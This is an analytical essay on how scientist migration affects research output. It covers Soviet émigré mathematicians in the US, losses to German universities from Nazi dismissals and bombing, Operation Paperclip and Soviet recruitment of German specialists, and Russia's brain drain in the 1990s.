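| American mathematicians, by similarity to Soviet work | Projected papers a year, 1992–99 | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 |
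| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least similar quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| All Americans and Soviet émigrés | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The émigrés' 371 papers a year filled most of the gap that the Americans left. In a longer projection, to 2008, the combined total is 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the influx, but the difference is not statistically significant. The results for citations are similar. Borjas and Doran conclude that American mathematics may have replaced some theorems with slightly more interesting ones, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what the displaced mathematicians would have proved.

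These totals are the weakest part of the study. The quarter of mathematicians whom the Soviets affected least published 39% more than projected, so the projection could easily be wrong by a few per cent overall. The projection also covers only people who were already publishing before 1990, so the totals would miss a gain like the one in chemistry, which came entirely from people who had not yet started.

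Borjas and Doran also found that doctoral students with a Soviet adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had a Soviet adviser, and the students of Americans who did Soviet-style research fared worse than before. On a rough calculation, the losses outweigh the gains. The comparison covers only people who completed a doctorate, so it does not settle whether the émigrés drew more people into mathematics.

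### Russian ideas in American papers

A drop in competitors' papers would matter less if American scientists had learned something they could not otherwise have known, and some clearly did. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that he had asked everyone in America who might help. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, came from a community that had worked extensively on such problems.

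Ganguli (2015), in *Immigration and Ideas*, tested whether this happened more widely, using American citations to papers that Russian scientists had written in Soviet times. She found that American scientists cited Soviet-era work in a field more often in cities where Russian émigrés in that field had arrived. She also paired each émigré's old papers with similar control papers, and found that citations to the émigré's papers rose relative to the controls after the move. The pairing helps to rule out the explanation that Americans were simply reading more Soviet work of every kind. They were certainly doing that too, as Borjas and Doran estimate that the share of American mathematical citations going to pre-1990 Soviet papers rose by 40% after the collapse.

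According to Ganguli, the émigrés' ideas most likely to spread were in papers that had already had a high impact, and in papers that American scientists could have obtained before, rather than in work that censorship had hidden. It seems that American scientists often began to use an available paper only once its author was nearby to explain why it mattered. They had missed important results in translations that had been available for decades.

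Citations are an imperfect measure of émigrés' influence. A scientist may cite a new colleague's old paper out of courtesy, or because the colleague refereed the article. Émigrés may have gone to cities where people were already interested in their work, which would make them look more influential than they were. Citations also miss unwritten skill, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought mattered most in weapons laboratories.

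### When newcomers add to output and when they displace

In *Does scientist immigration harm US science?*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) set out the general problem that foreign-trained scientists enlarge the workforce but may also push others out of it. Established Americans did not become more productive in either chemistry or mathematics, although the chemists look like a clear case of the first effect and the mathematicians of the second. The fields differed in whether anyone else could enter, which depended on what was in fixed supply.

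The number of academic posts in American mathematics was nearly fixed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, while the émigrés were arriving, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting departments rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the 82 leading departments it fell. Citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12%. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle in, but all of them refused.

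Unlike those foundations, the rescue committees of the 1930s often gave refugee scholars grants from money that would not otherwise have paid for an American. The Soviet case suggests that the Emergency Committee's preference for established scholars protected young Americans less than it seemed to. The Soviet émigrés were also experienced, but they still displaced beginners because a department with one vacancy can fill it at any level. The grants probably helped young Americans more than the preference did. Chemists could also work in industry, where a firm can hire another chemist if his inventions will cover his salary.

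Journal space is also limited, so a newcomer's paper can displace someone else's. The Patent Office has no such limit, so one chemist's patent need not prevent another's. Borjas and Doran tested the importance of journals by repeating their analysis in other countries. Soviet-style mathematicians lost more in countries that took in more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians published in the same international journals as everyone else. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, these two factors account for about 80% of the differences between countries in how much these mathematicians lost. Ten countries are too few for much confidence in that figure, and in a wider group of 26 the two factors explain about 20% to 40%. Still, the finding implies that a country's mathematicians could lose ground even if it admitted no émigrés.

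American researchers' responses then added to the difference. Moser and colleagues note that American mathematicians moved away from the émigrés' subjects to avoid competition, while young American chemists moved towards the subjects of émigré chemists. Attention may also have been scarce, since the leaders of a field can absorb only so much new work in a year.

None of these studies tests what happens when the supply of equipment is fixed, but the same logic should hold. A newcomer who needs a desk, or a laboratory bench that a university can buy in a few weeks, takes little from anyone else, but one who needs nights on the country's only large telescope takes them from another astronomer. The host then gains only to the extent that the newcomer uses those nights better.

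### What German universities lost

To measure the losses at home, Waldinger assembled data on every scientist in German and Austrian physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. The dismissals and the Allied bombing both affected departments unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists to the dismissals, but none of its physicists. British bomber crews flew mostly at night and could rarely hit a particular building, and from late 1940 they also targeted city centres themselves, so one department might burn down while another escaped.

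*Bombs, Brains, and Science* reports that losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the damage was still there in 1980, nearly half a century later. Losing 10% of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that damage did not last.

A 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* reports that bombed departments had recovered by 1961. By 1970 they were doing slightly better than departments that had not been bombed, perhaps because they had new buildings, although this result appears only in some versions of the analysis. Waldinger estimates that by 1980 the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers, or about a third, and that bombing had reduced the output of the departments it hit by 1,028 papers, or about 6%.

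The scientists whom the Nazis dismissed published only 1,181 such papers themselves, so most of the loss consists of papers that other people would have written. Some departments stayed smaller, which explains part of this, but Waldinger puts more weight on whom they hired. Good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that had lost its eminent ones had to settle for weaker candidates, who in turn attracted weaker ones. This would also explain why losing a top scientist did so much more harm. A department that lost someone in the top 5% by quality was 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations less productive in the long run, compared with 0.2 for the loss of a scientist of any quality. Many of the dismissed scientists were eminent. The 15% of physicists who lost their posts had received 64% of the citations to physics papers from before 1933.

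Germany probably lost fewer papers than the total of 9,576, because Waldinger compares departments that had dismissals with departments that did not. If an able young physicist who would once have gone to Göttingen went to Munich instead, he would count as a loss for Göttingen and a gain for Munich, even though Germany still had him. The world lost even less, because most of the émigrés kept working abroad.

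Waldinger's comparison between losing people and losing buildings also has limits. He could not find consistent records of the departments' equipment, so he measures the destruction of facilities without knowing what was in them. The loss of buildings also came to matter less partly because Germany rebuilt its universities within about fifteen years. A department in a country too poor to rebuild might not have recovered at all.

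### Students suffered and colleagues did not

Two of Waldinger's other papers seem to contradict each other. In the 2010 study, mathematics students whom the dismissals left in weaker departments did much worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in professor quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that losing eminent colleagues in their own department had no detectable effect on what established scientists published.

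The two groups' different needs plausibly explain the difference. A doctoral student depends on a professor for a problem worth working on, training, and a later recommendation, and in the 1930s a mathematics student could not easily get these from someone in another city. Established scientists already had training and a research programme, and they could still read their former colleagues' papers and write to them. For many, the closest collaborator had never worked in the same building.

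Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found in 2010 that when an eminent scientist died, that scientist's co-authors became less productive. So the absence of an effect in Germany means that sharing a department is a poor guide to who works with whom, not that scientists contribute nothing to one another's work.

The 2012 finding may understate the harm, because dismissals created vacancies and a colleague who stayed might have gained a promotion, a better laboratory or a larger share of the budget. It also concerns universities in the 1930s, when a paper in physics or mathematics usually had one or two authors. A large modern team might notice the loss of a colleague sooner.

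Together with the study of departments, the two results suggest how a loss of scientists became permanent. The people who stayed carried on much as before. The departments declined over the following decades as those people retired, because the best students had trained elsewhere and the best candidates no longer wanted to come. The gain in American chemistry also came through the next generation, while established inventors were largely unaffected. In both countries, a study that stopped after five years would have missed most of the effect.

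### When losing the laboratory does last

Waldinger cautioned that his result might not apply to fields that depend on expensive equipment. A mathematician in 1944 could work in a borrowed room, and much of what a chemist needed was for sale after the war. More recent evidence shows that some scientists never recover from losing a laboratory.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected about a hundred accidents, crimes, malfunctions and natural disasters that damaged research laboratories in Europe and North America, excluding any in which people were hurt. In January 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did about $4 million of damage to two laboratories doing cancer-related research. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Baruffaldi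 and Gaessler matched each head of a damaged laboratory with a similar scientist at another institution, 488 people in all, and compared what they published before and after.

The heads of damaged laboratories published 16% less than their counterparts, or 18% less when papers are weighted by impact. The gap had not closed twenty years later. The gap was about twice as large for papers in the top 5% by quality as for those in the bottom half. Scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth of material were hardly affected, and neither were colleagues in the same department whose laboratories were undamaged, so general disruption or a department's bad reputation is unlikely to be the cause.

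Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that recovery depended on what scientists had lost. Those who lost only generic equipment, which a laboratory can buy, published less for about two years at most and then recovered. Recovery was generally not possible for scientists who lost specialised material they had made themselves, such as home-built instruments, genetically engineered animals and collections of specimens, because they could not buy replacements for what had taken them years to make.

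This brings the study's findings closer to Waldinger's than they appear from the headline numbers. Bombs destroyed many ordinary rooms, benches and instruments, which departments could replace. They must also have destroyed some irreplaceable collections, but Waldinger followed departments, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. A department can recover by hiring someone new, even if the person who lost the collection never does. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study also cannot show whether people matter more than equipment, because nobody in their sample lost colleagues. Under their definition, an AI laboratory's chips are generic as long as they are still on sale.

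Older laboratories recovered better from these disasters. Scientists who had long been at their institution changed research topics after losing specialised material, and their output recovered, apparently because the material was no longer worth much and had kept them on an ageing subject. Those in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive, since the replacements were newer. Baruffaldi and Gaessler had to estimate a laboratory's age from how long its head had worked there. Long-serving heads are also likely to have more money and better connections, so some of the recovery may be due to seniority.

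## German scientists taken by the Allies after 1945

In 1947 the physicist Werner Kliefoth, mayor of Heidenheim in southern Germany, complained that his country could rebuild the factories the victors had dismantled but could not replace the scientists they had taken. The US Army had moved 400 scientists and their families to his town from Jena, in the Soviet zone (Hagmann, *Physicists as reparations*, 2023).

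The refugees of the 1930s needed someone abroad to take them in, but after Germany's defeat the occupying powers competed for its specialists, including many who had spent the war building weapons to use against them.

### From target list to citizenship

Allied intelligence teams followed the armies into Germany. Between 1944 and 1947 they wrote more than 3,000 reports on research at universities and companies and the key people involved. According to *What Was Operation Paperclip*, the Osenberg List, a catalogue of scientists and engineers who had worked for the Nazi state, turned up in a toilet at Bonn University. In the spring of 1945 the US Army began questioning captured specialists, and officials drew up lists of the people they wanted.

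In July 1945 the United States started Project Overcast, a secret programme to bring some German scientists over for temporary work. Its stated purpose was to shorten the war with Japan, which surrendered within weeks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*, protests against the military use of recent enemies then forced a change of name. In March 1946 Overcast was renamed Paperclip, for the paperclips on the files of the most valued candidates. President Truman approved the programme that September. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), a small office under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compiled the target lists and dossiers and ran the programme until 1962.

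Hans Ziegler, an engineer who had developed fuses for the German army, asked to come to the United States, though the Americans approached most of their recruits themselves. In March 1947 he signed a contract with the US Army Signal Corps and left for its laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, before a German denazification court had ruled on his past. The court eventually dropped the case because he was absent.

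Ziegler had no valid visa, so he lived in military custody. An officer reported regularly on his work and behaviour, and investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949 the Signal Corps sent him with an escort to Niagara Falls, where he crossed into Canada and came back, which gave him a lawful entry. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954, and became the laboratories' chief scientist.

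Some people the Americans invited refused, saying German research needed rebuilding. Others had little say in where they went. Alexander Smakula, who invented anti-reflective coatings for lenses, was on a British list until the Americans traded another crystal specialist for him. He later became a professor at MIT.

Recruitment continued long after the post-war emergency. In November 1952 Ziegler joined an army delegation hoping to hire 60 young experts in Austria and Germany, where American salaries strongly attracted candidates. Paperclip became Project 63 and then, in 1956, the Defense Scientist Immigration Program. By then officials worried more about communist connections than Nazi ones, and from 1955 they gave candidates polygraph tests. One serious breach came from inside the agency. William Henry Whalen, a former director of the JIOA, went to prison in 1967 for passing military secrets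 to the Soviet Union.

### How the screening bent

Truman's order excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi Party or had actively supported Nazi militarism. Nuremberg Media's *Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip* (2021) points out that a strict reading of the order ruled out most of the candidates. Among them were Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 rocket, and his colleague Arthur Rudolph.

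The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA) had a conflict of interest, because it prepared the dossiers on the scientists it wanted. When the American occupation authorities in Germany sent unfavourable security reports, the agency asked for revised ones. A report of September 1947 called Wernher von Braun a potential security threat, but by February 1948 a new version said that he might not be one. The journalist Linda Hunt exposed this practice in 1985 after studying the declassified files. In her book *Secret Agenda* (1991), she adds that officials soon ignored an early order to send alleged war criminals back to Europe for trial.

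Other agencies did little to check the JIOA. In August 1947 an American intelligence officer wrote to the JIOA about a German physicist. He said that the reliability of German scientists as a class was always in doubt, but that security decisions were not his responsibility. His letter is among the papers that the CIA (1948) later released.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Nazis And Axis Collaborators Were Used To Further U.S. Anti-Communist Objectives* (1985) that it had found no government programme to help Nazis immigrate. The same report has a section on the Nazi scientists and engineers whom the government brought to the United States. These are consistent only if a programme for hiring scientists does not count as a programme for helping Nazis, even when some of the scientists were Nazis.

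### Exploitation and denial

American officials distinguished exploitation, which meant recruiting foreign scientists to use their knowledge, from denial, which meant recruiting, moving or holding them so that a rival could not use it. The two often went together, since von Braun could not build rockets for both sides, but denial was also a reason to recruit scientists who would be useful only to the rival.

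In a memorandum to the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA) around the end of 1947, American intelligence officers reported a consensus that German atomic scientists could give the United States little help but might still contribute to another country's nuclear programme.

By 1949 denying scientists to the Soviet Union had become an aim in itself. Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone of Austria, and the JIOA had asked the CIA which Austrian scientists it should worry about. The CIA's *Nominations of Austrian Scientists to Critical List* (1949) sorted them into four groups: prominent scientists in Austria, less important ones there, Austrians abroad, and two men already under Soviet control. The return of those abroad "should be forestalled at all costs". Those abroad included Lise Meitner, who was 70 and living in Stockholm, Erwin Schrödinger in Dublin and Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich. The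 memorandum does not propose any work for them.

The group of prominent scientists in Austria included Hans Thirring, a theoretical physicist whom the CIA described as devoting all his efforts to pacifism and philosophy, and Georg Stetter, a nuclear physicist who was working on a device to remove coal dust from the air in mines. The United States had already given Stetter a contract "for denial purposes", according to the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency's *Critical List of Austrian Scientists* (1949).

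Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, was among the less important scientists. The CIA believed she was working in a Viennese factory that made simple medicines and kitchen scouring materials. To keep her from the Soviet Union, the JIOA brought her and her husband to New York in June 1953. They stayed in a hotel, still in military custody, while the JIOA looked for an employer for her. Most government laboratories were not interested or expected trouble with her security clearance. The JIOA wrote to more than 20 large companies before the chemical firm Monsanto hired her in January 1954.

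An internal CIA memorandum, *German Scientists* (1950), called denial "almost a complete failure". The Soviet Union had taken many of the best nuclear people early, and American offers of jobs, reopened laboratories and extra rations were too vague or were held up by immigration rules. In July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, who commanded US forces in Europe, recommended giving up on denial within the American zones and moving the most important people to America with their families. The US government relaxed its immigration controls, but the problem remained. Josef Schintlmeister, an Austrian physicist working for the Soviet Union, came to the American zone to recruit colleagues. American officials could not make him a firm job offer, so they considered kidnapping him or compromising him in the eyes of his employers, but he went back to Russia.

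A vitamin researcher whom American reports call Professor Scheuer left for the Soviet zone so that he could work. US forces had moved him and his assistants west in 1945 and promised him an institute, but then held him in a camp for more than a year. He ended up in Göttingen, where he, his wife and their two children shared nine square metres that also served as his workspace. The Soviet authorities offered him a fully equipped institute near Potsdam with 20 assistants. According to the report, he was not pro-Russian but cared more about being able to work than about whom he worked for. Around 200 other scientists on the American denial list could have crossed the zonal boundary as he did.

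### How many came to America

Paperclip, whose name modern proposals for recruiting AI researchers borrow, was smaller than its reputation. The published totals differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 642 | Specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes from May 1945 to December 1952 |
| About 900 | The historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of all specialists brought from Germany and Austria |
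| About 1,600 | The popular figure for arrivals, and also the number in the heading of a 1947 list of people the JIOA wanted |
| 1,704 | Names in the surviving case files |

The first two figures are consistent, since recruitment continued for about a decade after 1952. Neither of the larger figures is a count of arrivals. Hagmann notes that the case files include people who came by other routes or never left Europe. The files are also incomplete, because von Braun's dossier never reached the archive. Yet the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* describes them as dossiers on more than 1,500 specialists "who were brought to the United States", which may be one reason the number of files was mistaken for the number of immigrants.

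The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency's *Objective List of German and Austrian Scientists* (1947) is an even worse guide to who was taken, because it mixes people already in Ohio and Washington with others still in Germany. Those still in Germany included Otto Ambros, a chemical-weapons expert in Bavaria, whom an American court at Nuremberg convicted in 1948 for his part in slave labour at Auschwitz.

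### British and French recruitment

According to the historian Mick in *Serving Two Dictators*, Britain and France took fewer people than the Soviet Union and, like the United States, relied heavily on captured documents. Britain often only questioned specialists or kept them out of other countries' reach. It held ten leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, at a country house called Farm Hall. In October 1945, it had German rocket crews help launch three V-2s near Cuxhaven.

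France wanted people to build things, especially jet engines. A group under Hermann Oestrich, formerly of BMW, designed the Atar engine that later powered French Mirage fighters. Some Germans and Austrians turned down French contracts, even though the work was close to home. The aircraft engineer Willy Fiedler told the Americans that he disliked French political aims.

### Nuclear scientists in the Soviet Union

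The Soviet Union began with nuclear scientists in 1945, recruiting many of them in person. Isaak Kikoin, a physicist whom the Germans met as a colonel, persuaded the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz to come. Hertz had invented a way to separate isotopes by gaseous diffusion, and Kikoin ran Soviet research on that method. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had gathered well over a hundred technicians around a few good scientists, as the CIA officer Lowenhaupt reports in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*.

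It is hard to say how freely the German scientists went. The physicist Heinz Barwich was 33 and out of work, with three children and a fourth expected, and he later said that the decision to go was not difficult. Manfred von Ardenne, who built particle accelerators, had offered his services to the Americans, but the Red Army reached Berlin first. Soviet officials flew the biophysicist Adolf Krebs to Moscow without his consent. He returned to Germany and defected to the West in 1947.

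The German scientists taken to the Soviet Union did their most useful work on problems close to those they had worked on before. Nikolaus Riehl's group had made uranium metal in Germany and was soon making it in quantity at Elektrostal, near Moscow. After the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, Riehl received a Stalin Prize and became a Hero of Socialist Labour. A group under the chemist Peter Adolf Thiessen developed a porous nickel barrier that Soviet plants used after 1950 to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. But a reactor project at Obninsk failed, as did a search for uranium near Tashkent.

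Soviet engineers turned the German team's gas centrifuge into an industrial machine. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian member of the team, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia after his release, and his design became the basis for much of the world's later uranium enrichment. Lowenhaupt judged the centrifuge too early when he listed it, in the 1960s, among the German projects that never produced enriched uranium.

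The Soviet project evidently also shared the results of its espionage with its German scientists. When American analysts questioned returning Germans about their theory of gaseous diffusion, the formulae matched those in wartime papers by Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy. Some of what the Germans achieved therefore rested on American and British research.

### Operation Osoaviakhim

German rocket and aircraft engineers at first worked for the Soviet Union in laboratories that Soviet officials set up in their zone of Germany. Many joined willingly because the jobs came with food. By 1946 the arrangement worried the Soviet government, because the Germans were learning about Soviet plans for later rockets, Western spies could reach the engineers, and the laboratories broke Allied agreements to dismantle the German arms industry.

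RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* reconstructs the Soviet planning from Russian documents. In April 1946 the government ordered the aviation ministry to move 1,400 German engineers and workers to the Soviet Union. Ivan Serov, the senior Soviet security officer in Germany, then prepared a larger operation, code-named Osoaviakhim. He wanted to carry it out everywhere at once so that nobody had time to flee. His list had 2,200 names: 1,250 aircraft specialists, about 500 for rockets, 350 for radar and radio, and a few dozen in other fields.

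Early on 22 October 1946, about 2,500 police officers and accompanying soldiers went to the specialists' homes and told them to pack. Soldiers loaded the furniture onto trucks, and trains took the families east. Mick puts the number of specialists taken that night at about 2,300, while other accounts give figures as high as 2,500. Including their families, the total was perhaps 6,000 or 7,000 people. About 3,000 German specialists worked in the Soviet Union, including those who went earlier or later, and only a minority had university degrees.

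The Soviet Union gave the German scientists it took good pay and housing. Helmut Gröttrup, who led the main rocket group, earned 8,500 roubles a month and had a six-room villa and a chauffeur. Sergei Korolev, the Soviet chief designer, earned 6,000, and an ordinary Russian engineer about 1,000. But the Germans could not change jobs or leave, and for the first two months they could not write home. When Gröttrup protested against the deportation, officials warned him that he could end up in the Urals.

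The Germans also could not see what the Soviets were doing. Gröttrup's team proposed an improved rocket, the G-1, and in September 1947 about sixty Soviet experts and officers reviewed the plans. They approved the project and asked for more detail, but the Soviet Union never built the rocket. That autumn the Germans helped launch eleven V-2s. Over the next year the authorities moved almost the whole group to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where the Germans worked on problems without learning how their answers fitted into Soviet designs.

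The Germans in the Soviet Union were somewhat protected by their isolation. Soviet officials wanted results and cared little about converting them to communism, and the Germans could say things for which a Soviet citizen would have gone to a labour camp. Some celebrated Hitler's birthday in 1948. Thirteen specialists at one institute stayed away from work for a week over their expired contracts, apparently without punishment. But protest was risky, since courts sentenced two men to 25 years each for leading half-day strikes.

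At first, many of the German specialists in the Soviet Union worked hard because they thought success would get them home. But when they finished a project, they received a bonus and a new assignment. By about 1949, many leading specialists had concluded that success would not get them home, so they did what their contracts required and stopped suggesting anything new. Gröttrup and most of his group refused to work on an anti-aircraft missile. Some colleagues who agreed got home several years after the last of those who refused.

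The Soviet ministries eventually wanted to be rid of the German scientists, who were expensive and whose knowledge was going out of date. Those who had seen recent Soviet work had to spend one to five years on harmless tasks before leaving, so that any secrets they took with them would be old. Most rocket specialists went home in the early 1950s and the main group of nuclear scientists in April 1955, though some Germans remained until 1958. The delay protected fewer secrets than Soviet officials had hoped. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep his prize money, and Lowenhaupt says that Riehl and other returning scientists gave Western interrogators an extraordinary amount of technical detail.

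### Did willing recruits produce more?

The rocket engineers who went to America achieved far more than those who went to the Soviet Union. Von Braun's team built the US Army's first large ballistic missile, the rocket that launched the first American satellite in 1958, and the Saturn V that sent astronauts to the Moon. Gröttrup's team helped to reproduce the V-2, trained Soviet engineers and designed missiles that never flew. The two groups were unequal from the start, so the difference cannot simply be credited to consent. Von Braun and most of his senior colleagues had surrendered to the Americans, while Gröttrup had been an assistant to one of von Braun's department heads.

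Captured material explains much of the early rocket work in the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans shipped home parts for about 100 V-2s and about 14 tons of documents that von Braun's staff had hidden in a mine. The Soviet Union took over what remained of the production lines but wasted part of what it seized. Equipment lay in the snow beside the railway, and blueprints were lost in transit or disappeared into rival ministries. Both countries still launched V-2s within about two and a half years of the war's end. Because they had so much German hardware, those launches reveal little about whether the engineers had come willingly.

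The biggest obstacle to a fair comparison is that the two host countries also used the Germans differently. Mick points out that in 1946 Gröttrup had better working conditions and more influence over his work than von Braun, because the Soviet Union had a large rocket programme and the United States did not yet have one. Von Braun's great successes came later, after the US Army had put him in charge of developing new missiles. The Soviet government kept that role for Korolev and other Soviet engineers. The Germans on Gorodomlya were cut off from the test range and from current research, and a team of volunteers there would probably have fallen behind too.

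The Soviet Union did not need its German scientists to win the first round of the space race either. Gröttrup had been back in Germany for nearly four years when the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, though the comedian Bob Hope joked at the time that "their German rocket scientists were better than our German rocket scientists."

Changes within the Soviet groups are better evidence of the effects of coercion, because the people and the employer stayed the same. The Germans produced fewer new ideas once they understood that good work would not free them. Mick's explanation is that nobody can tell whether a scientist is unwilling or unable to be creative. A manager can count tonnes of uranium metal but cannot know which designs an engineer has kept to himself. Force therefore worked best where the Germans already knew the process and the product was easy to check. But isolation was also making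 them less useful over the same years, and its effect is hard to separate from that of coercion.

The Americans also relied on more than goodwill. Ziegler lived under guard for two years, and hunger in occupied Germany pushed people to sign with whoever would feed them. But the Americans offered their recruits a future in the United States. Of the first 16 Fort Monmouth specialists to take the oath for permanent residence, 11 were still at the laboratory about twenty years later, all in very high positions.

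Others used their freedom to leave military work. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, gave up his US Army post in 1952 for a better-paid job in American industry. Seven years later he patented a way of electrically isolating components on a single piece of semiconductor, a key step towards the integrated circuit.

### The moral case

Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built the V-2, the rocket that made the Allies want von Braun's team, in an underground factory near Nordhausen called the Mittelwerk. Thousands of them died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. The leading engineers visited the tunnels regularly. Mick cites research showing that Rudolph and Walter Dornberger, the general in charge of the rocket programme, had explicitly asked for prisoners.

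The main objection to Paperclip is that it gave such people immunity in exchange for their skills. An American military court did try Georg Rickhey, a former Mittelwerk official, in 1947, but acquitted him. Walter Schreiber, whom the National Archives describes as instrumental in medical experiments on camp inmates, left for Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. Rudolph helped build the Saturn V and kept his American citizenship until 1984, when he left the country after Justice Department investigators uncovered his role.

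The scientists defended themselves by saying that research was apolitical and that governments were responsible for how they used it. Von Braun said he had only wanted to reach the Moon, and pointed out that the Gestapo had once arrested him for saying so. He may have been telling the truth about his ambitions, but this does not answer the charge about the prisoners.

Officials had more practical arguments. They first argued that German help would shorten the war with Japan. After that war ended in August 1945, they relied mainly on the Soviet threat. National Geographic's *Operation Paperclip* quotes the historian Brian Crim as saying that the United States had to deny the scientists to the Soviet Union "by keeping them in the U.S." The Soviet Union was also recruiting Germans and overlooking Nazi pasts. Ferdinand Brandner, an aircraft-engine designer and ardent Nazi, was among its most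 energetic German recruits.

Keeping scientists from the Soviets cannot by itself justify giving them immunity, because a Western prison would also have kept them out of Soviet reach, as it did Ambros for a few years. The United States needed to free them and give them laboratories only to use their skills, so the defence of immunity has to rest on what they produced. That is a serious argument for von Braun's group, whose work would have been hard to replace quickly. It is much weaker for Schreiber and for the many recruits whose skills were useful but not rare.

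Officials had early warnings about the rocket engineers. Walter Jessel, a German Jew serving in the US Army, vetted them in the summer of 1945. Crim's essay for the Library of Social Science, *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, finds that the early reports on the team described its members' arrogance, duplicity and ideology with remarkable accuracy.

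## The Soviet collapse and the scientists who left, stayed or changed jobs

The government ran out of money to pay Soviet scientists, but it did not dismiss most of them, and no foreign power had conquered the country. By 1998 Russian research organisations had 44% as many staff as in 1990. Far more of the staff who left these organisations had changed jobs at home than had gone abroad.

### How the money ran out

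At the end of the 1980s the central budget paid for about 97% of Soviet science, and about three-quarters of research and development was connected with defence. That budget disappeared with the Soviet Union in December 1991, and the new Russian government wanted to demilitarise. Protesting researchers could not threaten it as striking miners or restless soldiers could. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, estimate from official statistics that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold during the 1990s, most steeply in the first year.

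| | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian science, % of gross national product | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Research staff, % of 1990 level | 86.3 | 78.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

Staff numbers fell more slowly than funding because institute directors stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries. The salaries were still tiny. Scientists in other former Soviet republics told Ganguli that they had earned as little as $7 a month, and some went unpaid for long periods (*Saving Soviet Science*, 2011). A household survey put the average Russian wage in 1993 at about $26 a month.

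Scientists were also now free to leave. Soviet exit controls had kept most of them from even attending conferences in the West. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) describes what followed as Russia's first large legal emigration of scientists since the Revolution and the Civil War.

### How many left, and how many only left science

Estimates of how many researchers went abroad between 1993 and 1996 range from about 7,000 to 40,000. Russia never carried out a full national survey, so each estimate relies on partial ones. The science ministry counted about 2,000 departures a year, which fits the low figure, but it included only people who had left permanently. The estimates probably differ mainly because of researchers who worked abroad on contract. In 1997 and 1998, about 1,000 researchers a year emigrated permanently, while another 4,000 to 5,000 a year worked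 abroad on contracts and might later come home, renew them or settle abroad. According to *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*, hundreds of thousands of professionals left temporarily for fellowships, sabbaticals and joint projects, and many of these stays gradually became permanent.

Figures from the receiving countries are inconclusive. Technion Canada's *Absorbing Soviet Scientists* says Israel alone received 11,000 scientists in the 1990s. But they came from the whole former Soviet Union, and Israel probably counted people by training, including some who had not worked in research for years.

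Many emigrants stopped being scientists. According to Dezhina and Graham, about 70% of the researchers who left around 1990 continued their careers at foreign universities and institutes. Emigration peaked in 1992 and 1993, and only 20% to 40% of the people who left in those two years stayed in science.

Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated in that period, ten took other work inside Russia. The ratio is rough, but according to official figures the internal loss was large and uneven. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 35% in higher education and 31% in industrial research, but by only 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did most of the country's basic research.

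The Academy's loss looks small partly because many researchers never resigned. These "ghost members", as Russians called them, stayed on an institute's books but earned their living elsewhere. Directors encouraged the practice because they then didn't have to find decent salaries, and they raised more money by renting out rooms. By one anecdotal estimate, only about a tenth of Russian researchers worked full time in science. Staff lists therefore understate how much research stopped, and they don't show how many ghost members would have come back if the pay had improved.

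### Who emigrated

Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays* followed more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in the top Soviet journals just before the collapse. Those who emigrated were younger, more likely to be men, and more productive than those who stayed. Russia's loss was therefore larger than the number of emigrants suggests.

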